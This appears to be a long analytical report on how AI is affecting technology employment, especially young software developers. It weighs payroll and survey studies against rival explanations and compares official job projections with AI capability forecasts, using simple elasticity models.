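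For every ten-point rise in the share of an occupation's workers expected to use AI, job postings fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations. The share of workers who moved from a job into unemployment each month rose by 0.14 percentage points, from a normal rate of about 1.1%. Chance could easily explain both results. The largest effects compatible with the data were a fall of about 8% in postings and a rise of 0.37 points in the monthly share of workers moving into unemployment.

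Hartley and colleagues go too far on layoffs when they conclude that these limits rule out anything close to the displacement people fear. A rise of 0.37 points would be a third of the normal rate, and some occupations differ by more than ten points in expected use. For two occupations 0.5 apart on the 0-to-1 exposure score, the same estimates allow a difference of about 0.6 points, more than half the normal rate. The study found no evidence of extra layoffs, but it could have missed a considerable number.

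One of their checks gave a different result. When they replaced the exposure score with one from Anthropic, which is based largely on what people already use Claude for, postings fell by 11% for every ten points of expected use, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. They distrust this result because the Anthropic score may pick out employers who were already cutting costs. But it may also better identify the occupations where AI makes a practical difference.

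The study is a weak test for technology workers. The US classification puts software developers, web designers and IT support staff in one of the 85 groups, and the estimates do not separate young workers from older ones. The postings data end in February 2025, before most engineers had used an AI agent. Hartley and colleagues did not ask all workers the fear question until March 2026, so the two years those workers were considering run until March 2028, and it is too early to tell whether they were wrong.

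### Young software developers

Payroll records give more detail about age. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. They followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms continuously in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by the same exposure score that Hartley and colleagues used.

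| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers in the sample | +6% |
| All workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 22 to 25, all occupations | -2% |
| Ages 22 to 25, the two most exposed fifths | -11% |
| Ages 22 to 25, the three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 35 to 49, the two most exposed fifths | about +10% |

The main result is that 19% fewer young people worked in exposed occupations in June 2026 than if their number had grown as fast as in the less exposed occupations since November 2022. For every 100 young people in exposed occupations in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026, and there would have been 110 at the faster growth rate.

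The shortfall in July 2025 was 15%, measured in the same way as the 19%. Earlier versions of the study gave 13% and then 16% as their main figures, but these came from a different calculation that allowed for changes at each firm. This has made the gap seem to be growing faster than it is.

The drop was steeper for software developers. ADP Research reports that in July 2025 employment of developers aged 22 to 25 was 20% below its late-2022 peak. It was mostly flat for developers aged 26 to 30 and had grown for older ones. In the October 2026 update of Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which tracks the same kind of records every month, the youngest developers still show large declines, and the next-youngest groups now show modest ones. The declines may be spreading to older age groups. The shift could also come from changes in the data, because the set of firms varies slightly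 with each update and the researchers have revised their processing methods.

Employers reduced the number of young workers mostly by hiring fewer of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people left their jobs at a lower rate after 2022, and that among young workers this rate fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in others. A group of 22- to 25-year-olds shrinks quickly when hiring slows because workers leave the group when they turn 26. If a company has 100 developers in that age range and 25 turn 26 in a year, it must hire 25 young replacements to keep the number at 100. If it hires 15, it will have 90 a year later without having dismissed anyone.

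This pattern matches some of the survey fears better than others. The Toronto students who expected AI to replace entry-level roles had good reason to worry about their first job. Experienced engineers who told Giray and colleagues that AI would not replace them have been right so far, and those who also expected the job market to shrink were right at least about jobs for beginners. The records give little support to the expectation that AI would cause mass dismissals by now.

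Pay has changed much less than employment. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew a little more slowly in jobs exposed to AI, at all ages. Starting pay for young recruits was not clearly related to exposure. However, ADP's base pay figures leave out bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of an engineer's income, so a technology company could have cut total pay without changing the figures.

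The strongest evidence that AI is involved comes from differences in how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand over whole tasks from those where they mostly work through tasks with the AI. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about ten points more for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's automation score. The effect shrank with age and was close to zero for workers over 40. Collaborative use was not linked to falling employment, and workers over 40 did slightly better where it was common. High interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern.

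### Other explanations for the fall

Software companies hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, when interest rates were low and customers had moved online. November 2022 is a poor starting point for measuring changes in developer employment because employment of the youngest developers was then near its peak. A hypothetical company with 100 young developers in 2019, 130 at the end of 2022 and 104 now has 20% fewer than at the peak but still more than before the boom.

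Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether the boom explained the gap by leaving out technology firms and, separately, computer occupations. The results were similar, which is good evidence that the boom does not explain the gap across the whole economy. The test is little help in explaining why the number of young developers fell, because it leaves developers out.

They also tracked the most exposed occupations from 2018. Employment of young workers in these occupations, relative to the least exposed ones, rose by about 13 percentage points during the pandemic and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall had undone the rise by November 2022. The other 17 came later, and a simple return to normal would not explain them. But this calculation groups software workers with accountants, receptionists and other exposed workers, and software hiring may have followed a different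 path.

Interest rates are the most discussed rival explanation. The US Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and companies cut back on projects that would pay off only years later. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. Controlling for interest rates barely changed their estimate, and the gap kept widening after rates stabilised and began to fall.

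Their measure of sensitivity to interest rates dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. They acknowledge that it may not capture how the 2022 rate rises affected knowledge workers. A start-up that pays its developers with investors' money could be very sensitive to interest rates, and data about builders would not show this.

In the same February 2026 note, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared young workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that affects the whole firm equally. With this comparison, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. They conclude that other factors caused at least part of the earlier fall, and that the drop among young software developers has several causes. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap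 for Young Workers*, report that these within-firm estimates have since become more sensitive to technical choices, though they still point in the same direction.

A change in US tax law also made developers more expensive. From 2022, companies had to spread the deduction for research costs, including software development, over several years instead of taking it all in the year they paid. A start-up that earned $2 million and spent all of it on developers in the United States would previously have had no taxable profit. Under the new rule, it could deduct only a tenth of their pay in the first year, so it would owe tax on $1.8 million it had already spent.

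Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue against the tax explanation by again citing their results without technology firms and computer occupations, but those results leave the question open for developers. The timing is more informative, because young workers' employment in exposed occupations kept falling after July 2025, when Congress restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States. The tax rule may have contributed to the early decline, but it can hardly explain why the decline continued.

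Education is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Many exposed occupations require a degree, and students who went to university during the pandemic may have learned less. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers shrank from 18 points to 9. In a second sample it shrank from 19 to 6, and the 6-point gap could be due to chance. But the adjustment may also remove a real effect of AI, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge universities teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the figures with and without the adjustment as the two ends of a range.

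The payroll data are also missing about 30% of job titles, and the researchers fill in many of them from the same worker's other records. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by 12% with these titles filled in and by 8%, a third less, without them.

Comparing the payroll data with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, raises a similar doubt about the size of the gap between the most and least exposed young workers. Between 2022 and 2024, that gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the survey. Most of the difference between the two sources comes from education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, which employ most technology workers, the gap was 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. The payroll figures are therefore a better guide to technology workers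 than to the whole labour market.

### Studies that find small effects

Several economists have looked for the same effects and found little. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Brynjolfsson's research centre, summarises their work in *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). Humlum and Vestergaard found that young workers in exposed occupations also fell behind in Denmark, but no more so at firms that encouraged their staff to use AI. If AI were the cause, one would expect a stronger pattern where people used AI more.

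This is a serious objection, but a firm can respond to AI without using it. A bank that expects AI agents to write most of its code in two years may stop recruiting graduates now, before it has bought any agents. Encouragement is also a rough measure of use, because many employees use AI without being asked. In the United States, contrary to the Danish result, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, while senior employment hardly changed.

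Chen and Stratton's comparison of software firms found no significant effect of coding agents on employment, but it has the same limitation as the Danish study. Firms without agents may also have hired less because they expected to get them.

The Budget Lab at Yale has repeatedly analyzed the US government's monthly household survey and found little relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and its total employment. That result is compatible with the payroll study. People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the payroll sample, and a little over half of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. Even a 19% shortfall in that exposed group amounts to less than 1% of all jobs in the sample. The monthly survey also interviews too few young people in any one occupation to give a precise figure for them.

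In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied June to August 2026, because most graduates look for their first job in summer. They found no spike in unemployment among recent US graduates compared with earlier summers, or with older graduates and young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate, but the rate still did not rise significantly in 2026.

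A graduate who wanted to be a software engineer and now works in a shop is counted as employed, so unemployment figures don't show the change. In the payroll data, employment fell in exposed occupations but grew in less exposed ones, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2%. Many graduates may have found jobs outside the fields they trained for. Fairlie and Wu also covered graduates in all subjects, and computer science graduates are too small a share to change the average much.

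Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment was higher where remote work was more available. Lambert and Schindler studied online professional profiles and job adverts and found that remote work explained the fall in junior hiring that others attribute to AI. Managers may avoid hiring beginners if nobody is in the office to train them. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap persisted in their payroll data after they allowed for remote work, and also among occupations that people can't do from home. Remote work and AI could both be reducing junior hiring in software teams, where both are unusually common.

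### Designers, researchers and data workers

Official occupational categories fit engineering much better than the other disciplines. ADP matches job titles to the 2010 version of the US occupational classification, which has no code for user researchers or data scientists. The payroll study therefore offers only indirect evidence about these workers.

Software developers and computer programmers are in the most exposed fifth of occupations, as are market research analysts, the nearest match to user researchers. Graphic and industrial designers are in the next fifth, and chemists, one kind of research scientist, are in the middle fifth. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 18 points more in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed occupations, and about 15 points more in the second most exposed fifth.

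Young designers would have done nearly as badly as young people in the most exposed jobs if designers were typical of their fifth of occupations, ranked by AI exposure, but occupations within a fifth vary widely. Employment of young workers rose in about 30% of the occupations in the most exposed fifth, so the average for a fifth cannot show what happened to designers or user researchers. The records can't confirm that researchers and data workers were right to fear job loss more than engineers did.

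Employers' own reports are more optimistic. Gerosa, Lawson and Hermansen (2026), in *2026 State of Tech Talent Report*, surveyed 400 people who hire, train or manage technical staff around the world for the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. They asked how AI had affected headcount. The net shares reporting an increase were:

| Role | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | +54% | +60% |
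| Software development | +24% | +28% |
| Technical management | +19% | +22% |
| IT operations | +13% | +17% |
| Testing | +12% | +16% |
| Entry-level technical jobs | +6% | +8% |

The roles do not include design, user research or data analysis. Entry-level jobs come last, which fits the payroll data, but even for those jobs more employers reported an increase than a decrease.

These figures count every employer equally, regardless of size. If three companies each hire five engineers because of AI and a fourth dismisses 2,000, the net effect is +50%, although 1,985 jobs have gone. In the Linux Foundation survey, companies with 20,000 or more employees were the only group with a negative result for 2025, at -4%, while groups of smaller companies ranged from +28% to +42%. Gerosa and colleagues suggest that smaller companies may be hiring people whom the largest ones let go, but the survey did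 not follow workers between companies.

The Linux Foundation sells training and certification, and its report's subtitle describes "a skills crisis with an upskilling answer". Its respondents may also come disproportionately from companies investing in AI, as Gerosa and colleagues acknowledge. They cite Federal Reserve research by Crane and Soto that gives a more neutral picture of engineering, in which employment of coders kept growing after generative AI arrived, but much more slowly than before.

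### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Amazon, Microsoft, Intel, Verizon, HP, IBM and Block have cited AI as a reason for large layoffs since 2025, according to Hartley and colleagues. Gerosa and colleagues cite a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which found that employers gave AI-related reasons for 54,836 US job cuts in 2025. Employers announced about 1.2 million cuts in total that year, so they attributed roughly one in twenty to AI.

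A layoff announcement is weak evidence of why a company cut jobs. Executives write it partly for investors, who would probably rather hear that AI has made the company more efficient than that it hired too many people or that sales are falling. Gerosa and colleagues suggest that the economy, post-pandemic corrections and geopolitical pressure may all have contributed to recent layoffs, and that these causes get less scrutiny when AI is a more appealing explanation.

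Layoffs announced as "because of AI" can also have very different causes. For example, a software company might have doubled its engineering staff in 2021, seen its growth slow and now want to spend billions on data centres. It dismisses 3,000 people and mentions AI in the announcement. Agents might now do the work of 500 of them, while the company dismissed another 1,000 to pay for the data centres and the other 1,500 because it never needed them. In that case AI has displaced only 500 people, but a count based on announcements would include all 3,000.

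These counts can also be too low. A company that fears bad publicity may blame a reorganisation when it has replaced people with AI agents. Employers who stop recruiting juniors have nothing to announce, so the counts also leave out this change, which payroll records show most clearly.

Records of unemployment benefit claims are harder to misrepresent. Hyman and colleagues studied claims in California, where many technology companies are based. Hartley and colleagues cite that work as evidence that AI has had a limited effect on layoffs overall, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite it as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in jobs exposed to AI. Both readings can be correct, because a rise among one group of graduates may hardly change the state total.

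To show that AI caused a particular layoff, a researcher would need to know what the dismissed workers did and who or what does that work now. A company's claim that AI caused the layoff is probably true if agents do the same work a year later, and probably false if the company has hired cheaper staff to do it or dropped the product. Companies rarely publish these details, but the dismissed workers' former colleagues often know them.

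## Forecasts of technology work five to ten years ahead

The payroll records end in June 2026, but many of the surveyed workers were worried about the 2030s. Forecasters who look that far ahead disagree much more than the economists who study the past few years. The US government projects about 10% more software developers in 2035 than in 2025, while one group of AI forecasters thinks AI may well be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) describes three views of the future, in which AI hollows out jobs, reshapes them gradually or creates new ones, and adds that all three could happen at once.

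### Four kinds of forecast

Workers, government statisticians, employers and AI researchers have all made forecasts. Giray and colleagues asked engineers in 2025 about the next five years. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics published the newest official figures in *Employment Projections* (2026) and gives more detail in its occupational profiles *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* and *Web Developers and Digital Designers*. Employers gave their expectations for 2025 to 2030 in the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025).

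*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, gives the latest forecast dates from the AI Futures Project, a research group known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, and reports that AI progress was running well ahead of the group's earlier forecasts. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress, and gave dates in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

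| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers surveyed by Giray and colleagues | 2025 | 62% reject the idea that AI will replace their role within five years; 54% expect a smaller job market |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | August 2026 | 2025 to 2035: software developers +10%, web and digital interface designers +6%, data scientists +34.6%, computer and information research scientists +21.8%, all jobs +3.5% |
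| Employers, in the World Economic Forum report | January 2025 | 2025 to 2030: software developers and UI/UX designers among the ten fastest-growing roles, graphic designers in decline |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A 35% to 65% chance before 2028 of AI that can automate all white-collar work |
| Ege Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | Full automation by 2040 as likely as not |

The forecasters predict different things. The bureau projects the number of jobs, and the employers said which roles they expect to grow. The AI forecasters predict what AI will be able to do, which affects jobs only once companies use it.

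The percentages can also be misleading about scale. In its previous projections, for 2024 to 2034, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put growth at 33.5% for data scientists and 15.8% for software developers. That meant 82,500 more data scientists but 267,700 more developers, because there were already about seven times as many developers.

### What each forecaster assumes about AI

Workers rarely say how good they expect AI to become. An engineer who does not expect AI to replace her within five years may be picturing tools slightly better than today's, or much better ones that still need someone to direct them. Some of the most optimistic figures also look only a year ahead. *Software developers are the vanguard of how AI is redefining work*, a World Economic Forum opinion article about BairesDev's Dev Barometer survey, reports that 65% of developers expected their role to be redefined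 in 2026. The article presents this as a sign that AI is expanding skilled jobs instead of replacing them, but 65% also worried about falling behind if they did not keep teaching themselves.

*Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) explains that the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats AI like any earlier technology and assumes that technological change will continue at its past pace. The bureau's methods can't capture extremely rapid change. It adjusts an occupation's projection for a new technology only when research gives clear expectations about the effect on jobs.

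Machovec and colleagues projected strong job growth for software developers because they found no clear evidence that AI would reduce overall demand for them. They noted that AI suits the work well, which could reduce the number of developers needed. But cheaper software could also raise demand for it, and companies need developers to build and maintain AI systems. The projection used information available in June 2024, before most engineers had used an AI agent.

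The bureau's newer projections are lower for some data workers. WageDex, a website that republishes the official figures, shows almost no change (-0.1%) for database administrators from 2025 to 2035, whereas Machovec and colleagues gave +8.2% for 2023 to 2033. Database administrators keep existing databases running, and AI tools can do many of their tasks. Projected growth for database architects, who design new databases, fell less, from 10.8% to 9.4%.

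Employers in the World Economic Forum survey estimated that people working alone did 47% of work tasks in 2025, technology did 22%, and the two together did 30%. They expected a moderate shift towards machines by 2030, with the three shares nearly equal. The World Economic Forum points out that these shares do not show whether the total amount of work will grow or shrink.

The report appeared in January 2025, and the survey's respondents knew little of coding agents. According to the World Economic Forum, the survey covered more than 1,000 companies with over 14 million workers, an average of roughly 14,000 each. These employers may therefore be more like the largest companies in the Linux Foundation survey, which on balance reported cutting technical jobs, than like the start-ups that are hiring.

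The AI Futures Project assumes that AI will soon do AI research and so speed up its own improvement. Lifland and colleagues expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, which they define roughly as the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, so a treaty or new law could make the dates wrong even if the forecasters were right about the technology.

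The bureau and the AI Futures Project disagree most sharply about research scientists. The bureau expects computer and information research scientists to be among the ten fastest-growing occupations, partly because companies will need them to develop AI. The project expects AI to overtake the best of them within about a year.

### Why higher productivity does not settle the number of jobs

Many arguments about the future of engineering begin with a claim about productivity. If an engineer with AI can do the work of two, employers would need half as many engineers to produce the same amount of software. But cheaper software may lead customers to buy more of it, in which case employers would need more engineers than that.

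Economists use the price elasticity of demand, written e, to measure how much the quantity sold responds to a change in price. A 1% price cut raises the quantity sold by about 0.5% if e is 0.5, and by about 1.5% if e is 1.5.

Suppose 100 engineers build 100 apps a year, and the price of an app just covers the engineers' wages. AI then multiplies each engineer's output by a factor A, while wages stay the same. Each app now takes 1/A as much labour, so its price falls to 1/A of what it was. Customers then buy A^e times as many apps, where e is the price elasticity of demand. Since each engineer builds A times as many, the number of engineers needed is multiplied by A^e / A, or A^(e-1).

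If output per engineer doubles, A is 2:

| Elasticity (e) | Price of an app | Apps sold | Engineers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Half | 141 | 71 |
| 1 | Half | 200 | 100 |
| 1.5 | Half | 283 | 141 |

The same doubling of productivity therefore removes 29 jobs out of 100, leaves the number unchanged or adds 41, depending on how customers respond. Larger productivity gains magnify the effect in either direction. If A is 10, employment falls from 100 to 32 when e is 0.5 and rises to 316 when e is 1.5. Two forecasters could agree on how much AI helps engineers and still disagree about whether engineers' jobs are at risk.

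Nobody knows how much demand for software work will respond to changes in its price in the 2030s. The extra work that Anthropic's staff did with Claude suggests that people find more uses for software work when it becomes cheaper. But those staff work at a fast-growing company with money to spend on experiments. A hospital that needs one booking system will not buy a second just because the price has halved, although it may ask for more features.

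The formula can also be used to estimate the price elasticity implied by an official projection. If output per developer doubles by 2035 and cheaper software is the only reason for new demand, the bureau's projected 10% growth in developers implies an elasticity of about 1.14. But a growing population and new products would raise demand even if prices stayed the same. If they raised it by 30%, the same projection would imply an elasticity of only 0.76, so the number of developers could grow even if demand for software were not very sensitive to price.

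Changing the model's simplifying assumptions can reverse its result. Prices may not fall as far as costs, because a software company with few competitors can keep part of the saving as profit, and computing power also costs money. Suppose output per engineer doubles but the price falls only to 71% of its old level. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise to 168 apps and the company needs 84 engineers, compared with 141 if the price had halved.

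Elasticity can also fall as a market fills up. An article from the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the example of warehouses, where automation may lower prices and expand online shopping so much that the total number of warehouse workers grows. Once online shopping stops growing, further automation reduces their number. Software could follow the same course. If e is 1.5 for the first doubling of productivity and 0.5 for the second, the number of engineers rises from 100 to 141 and then returns to 100. A survey taken after the first doubling would record only the increase.

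Wages might also change. If employers need fewer engineers, they may cut pay instead of jobs, and some engineers would then leave for other work. Most importantly, the formula assumes that every extra app still needs some human labour. If AI does the whole job, customers can buy ten times as many apps without employers hiring any more engineers.

### Bottleneck tasks

A bottleneck task is one that AI can't do and that the product can't do without. Suppose AI takes over a share of an engineer's work and does it instantly, while the rest takes as long as before. When AI does half the work, the engineer can handle twice as many projects. When it does 90%, she can handle ten times as many, because each project needs only a tenth of the time she used to give it. In general, A equals 1 divided by the share of the work left to people. Starting from 100 engineers, the elasticity formula then gives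 these numbers:

| Share of the work AI does | Output per engineer | Engineers needed if e = 0.5 | Engineers needed if e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 71 | 141 |
| 90% | 10 times | 32 | 316 |
| 99% | 100 times | 10 | 1,000 |
| 100% | No engineer needed | 0 | 0 |

The figure of 1,000 is unrealistic because customers would run out of uses for new software long before that point. But the table shows why employment in the 2020s may not predict employment in the 2030s well. Where demand responds strongly to price, the number of engineers can rise as long as people do some part of the work, then collapse when AI can do all of it.

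Checking can also be a bottleneck, and it can grow as AI does more. An engineer who spends 25 hours a week writing code and ten checking it could handle 3.5 times as many projects if agents did all the writing, but only 1.75 times as many if AI's code took twice as long to check.

Forecasters disagree about how long the bottlenecks will last. Patel (2026) argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity. A new employee remembers last week's corrections and gradually learns what her manager wants, which takes more than skill at each separate task. Patel thinks it is "totally wrong" to conclude that a system such as OpenAI's GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work. Patel nevertheless expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 2030, so on this view the bottleneck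 may last only a few years.

Customers may still want to talk to a human designer, and companies will still need someone accountable for the work. These needs could outlast the technical limits of AI, but they protect a job only in proportion to the time they take up.

Measures of AI exposure reveal little about bottlenecks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published alongside the new projections, combines five existing measures to sort occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure. The bureau warns that the three theoretical measures consider only what AI could do by mid-2023 and that all five treat a job as a bundle of separate tasks or abilities. An occupation in which AI can do 95% of the tasks would therefore score much the same whether the other 5% were dispensable or essential.

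The bureau also says that a category is not a forecast of growth or decline. TechInformed reports that web developers are among the 206 occupations in the highest group, yet the bureau projects that their number will grow 4% by 2035.

### The speed of AI progress

The forecasters' dates for full automation depend heavily on whether AI can speed up its own development. Lifland and colleagues base much of their November update on an estimate by the nonprofit METR. METR thought Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast.

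The size of the acceleration surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of one that large by November. They then projected the trend forward using several methods, most of which put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. All the forecasters concluded that it would probably arrive in 2027.

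Several of these methods draw on the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, the assumption that reproduces the 1.7, AI's contribution would be between about 1.2 and 2.4 times. At 1.2, AI would be helping researchers noticeably but would be much further from replacing them. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

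On Patel's podcast, Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about the likelihood of a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI research so much that progress accelerates enormously without more computer chips or real-world data. Erdil says this feedback loop might produce ten years of progress in six months, but puts the chance of such a singularity within three years at 10% to 20% because there is too little evidence that the loop would last. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. If better AI also needs many more chips and experiments, progress will depend on how fast companies can build data centres and run those experiments.

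Erdil's position still differs greatly from the bureau's assumption that technological change will continue at its past pace. Erdil's median of 2040 means even odds of full automation by then, only five years after the bureau's projection ends. Erdil expects that AI in 2027 will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

A forecast given as a single number leaves out this kind of uncertainty. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI does all software developers' work by 2035, so that their employment falls to zero, and an 80% chance that the bureau is right and employment grows by 10%. The average is a 12% fall, although employment would not fall by 12% in either case. A student choosing a degree would do better to know the two possibilities than the average, because she might prepare for them differently.

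Milestones in AI forecasts can also sound more like job forecasts than they are. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. It defines this milestone as the point at which a company building advanced AI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could reach that point without laying off its engineers, just as many companies would probably give up their accountants before their computers but still employ accountants.

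### Slow changes inside companies

Even a very capable AI agent affects jobs only after companies change how they work. Machovec and colleagues argue that employers and workers need time to find the best way to use a new technology, and that new technologies have displaced workers more slowly than technologists expected. They point to smartphones, which probably changed tasks in many workplaces but displaced few workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics article adds that companies may cut jobs by not replacing people who leave, which slows an occupation's decline.

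Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company that has fully reorganised around agents needs half as many engineers for the same output, and that a tenth of all companies reorganise each year. If output stays the same, engineering employment falls to 75% of its original level after five years and to 50% after ten. Two forecasters with the same assumptions could therefore give very different numbers if one looks five years ahead and the other looks ten.

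Software companies may reorganise faster than most because their work is already on computers and many of their engineers already use agents. But the firms that Chen and Stratton studied did not finish significantly more tasks after adopting agents. A company might need to change its review process and how it chooses projects before it benefits.

New companies can avoid much of this delay. A start-up that has used agents from the beginning has no old process to replace, and might take customers from a competitor with a large engineering team. The competitor would then cut jobs without having reorganised. Employers can also stop hiring juniors before they reorganise. Employment could therefore change quickly even though slow reorganisation delays most of AI's effect on jobs.

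The bureau projects about 106,100 openings a year for software developers and testers together, but job growth accounts for only about 18,500 of these. The rest, more than four-fifths, depend on employers replacing people who retire, leave the labour force or move to another occupation. If employers added the new jobs but filled only half of the vacancies left by departures, the number of developers and testers would fall by about 25,000 a year instead of growing.

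### Job titles that stop being comparable

Forecasters count people by job title, which works only if a title keeps roughly the same meaning. Titles are becoming less reliable now that designers ship code and engineers build screens. The bureau's profile of web developers notes that AI may let people in other occupations do basic web development, in which case some of that work would continue under titles unrelated to the web.

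Suppose a company has 50 web developers and 50 designers. AI agents let the designers build simple pages, so the company needs 20 fewer web developers. If it dismisses them, its records show a 40% fall in web developers. If it keeps them and calls them designers, its records also show a 40% rise in designers, although nobody has lost a job. A forecaster who predicted a boom in design would then appear to have been right, even though only 20 people's job titles had changed.

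Official projections differ for two similar occupations. WageDex shows jobs for computer programmers falling 7.3% from 2025 to 2035, while the bureau projects 10% growth for software developers. The bureau says developers design programs and programmers write the code, but that some developers also write code. As agents write more of the code, employers may advertise for developers where they once advertised for programmers. Part of the projected growth in developer jobs could therefore come from the decline in programmer jobs.

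A similar split appears in design. Employers in the World Economic Forum survey expected rapid growth in jobs for user interface and user experience designers, but a decline for graphic designers. In the report's 2023 edition, employers had expected moderate growth for graphic designers. A single forecast for "designers" would average two groups with different prospects. A graphic designer who learned to design interfaces would move from one group to the other.

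The official projections have no separate category for user researchers. The bureau's profile of digital designers includes testing whether a website or interface is easy to use, so the projected 6% growth in web and digital interface designers could include more research work or less. The figure is therefore of little use to a researcher deciding whether to stay in the profession.

Forecasts can also mislead by treating everyone with the same job title as equally vulnerable. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics article, some estimates counted all three million drivers in a broad category as threatened by self-driving trucks, although only 1.7 million drove heavy trucks and not all of those drove the long motorway routes best suited to automation. "Software developer" is a similarly broad category. The projections group an engineer who builds standard web shops with one who maintains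 a power station's control software, but AI agents may affect their jobs very differently.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Machovec and colleagues give the example of photographic process workers. In the early 2000s, when digital cameras were about to replace film, the bureau projected that employment in the occupation would fall by 23.6% from 2004 to 2014. It fell by 67%, from 86,300 to 28,800, and by 2023 only 9,200 workers remained. The bureau correctly projected a decline when the historical data showed none, but the loss was almost three times as large as it had projected.

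In the second example, the bureau was right to wait. Many people in the 2010s expected self-driving vehicles to replace truck drivers, but the bureau thought the effect too uncertain and left its projection unadjusted. The number of heavy truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023. Machovec and colleagues chose both cases to explain the bureau's method, so the cases do not show how often it succeeds. They also illustrate a drawback of the bureau's caution, which is that a decline can go much faster than a gradual projection allows when a technology is ready and cheap.

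The bureau has been lowering its growth projections for software developers. CareerFitter's *Software Developer, Quality Assurance Analyst, or Tester* cites an official projection of 25% growth from 2022 to 2032 for developers and testers combined. For developers alone, projected growth fell from 17.9% for 2023 to 2033 to 15.8% for 2024 to 2034 and 10% for 2025 to 2035. Machovec and colleagues gave a projection of almost two million developers in 2033, but the newest projection is fewer than 1.9 million in 2035.

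The bureau's figures show 1,692,100 developers in 2023 and 1,717,800 in 2025, an increase of 1.5%. Steady growth towards the 2033 figure in the 2023 projection would have produced a little over 3%. Two years are too short to judge a ten-year projection, and a weak job market can recover. The shortfall also doesn't show that AI was responsible, because there are other explanations for weak hiring. Still, anyone who chose software engineering in 2023 because of the official outlook relied on a forecast that the bureau has since cut by almost half.

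In *The Future of Employment*, the best-known automation forecast of the 2010s, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated how easily computers could take over each of 702 occupations. They used a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that learns from labelled examples and assigns probabilities to the rest. They concluded that about 47% of US employment was at risk.

Many readers took this as a prediction that almost half of all jobs would disappear. US employment instead grew by 10.9% between 2015 and 2025, according to the bureau. That growth contradicts the popular reading, but it is a poor test of Frey and Osborne's estimate of how susceptible existing jobs were to automation. Total employment can rise while many susceptible jobs disappear, if people find work in other occupations.

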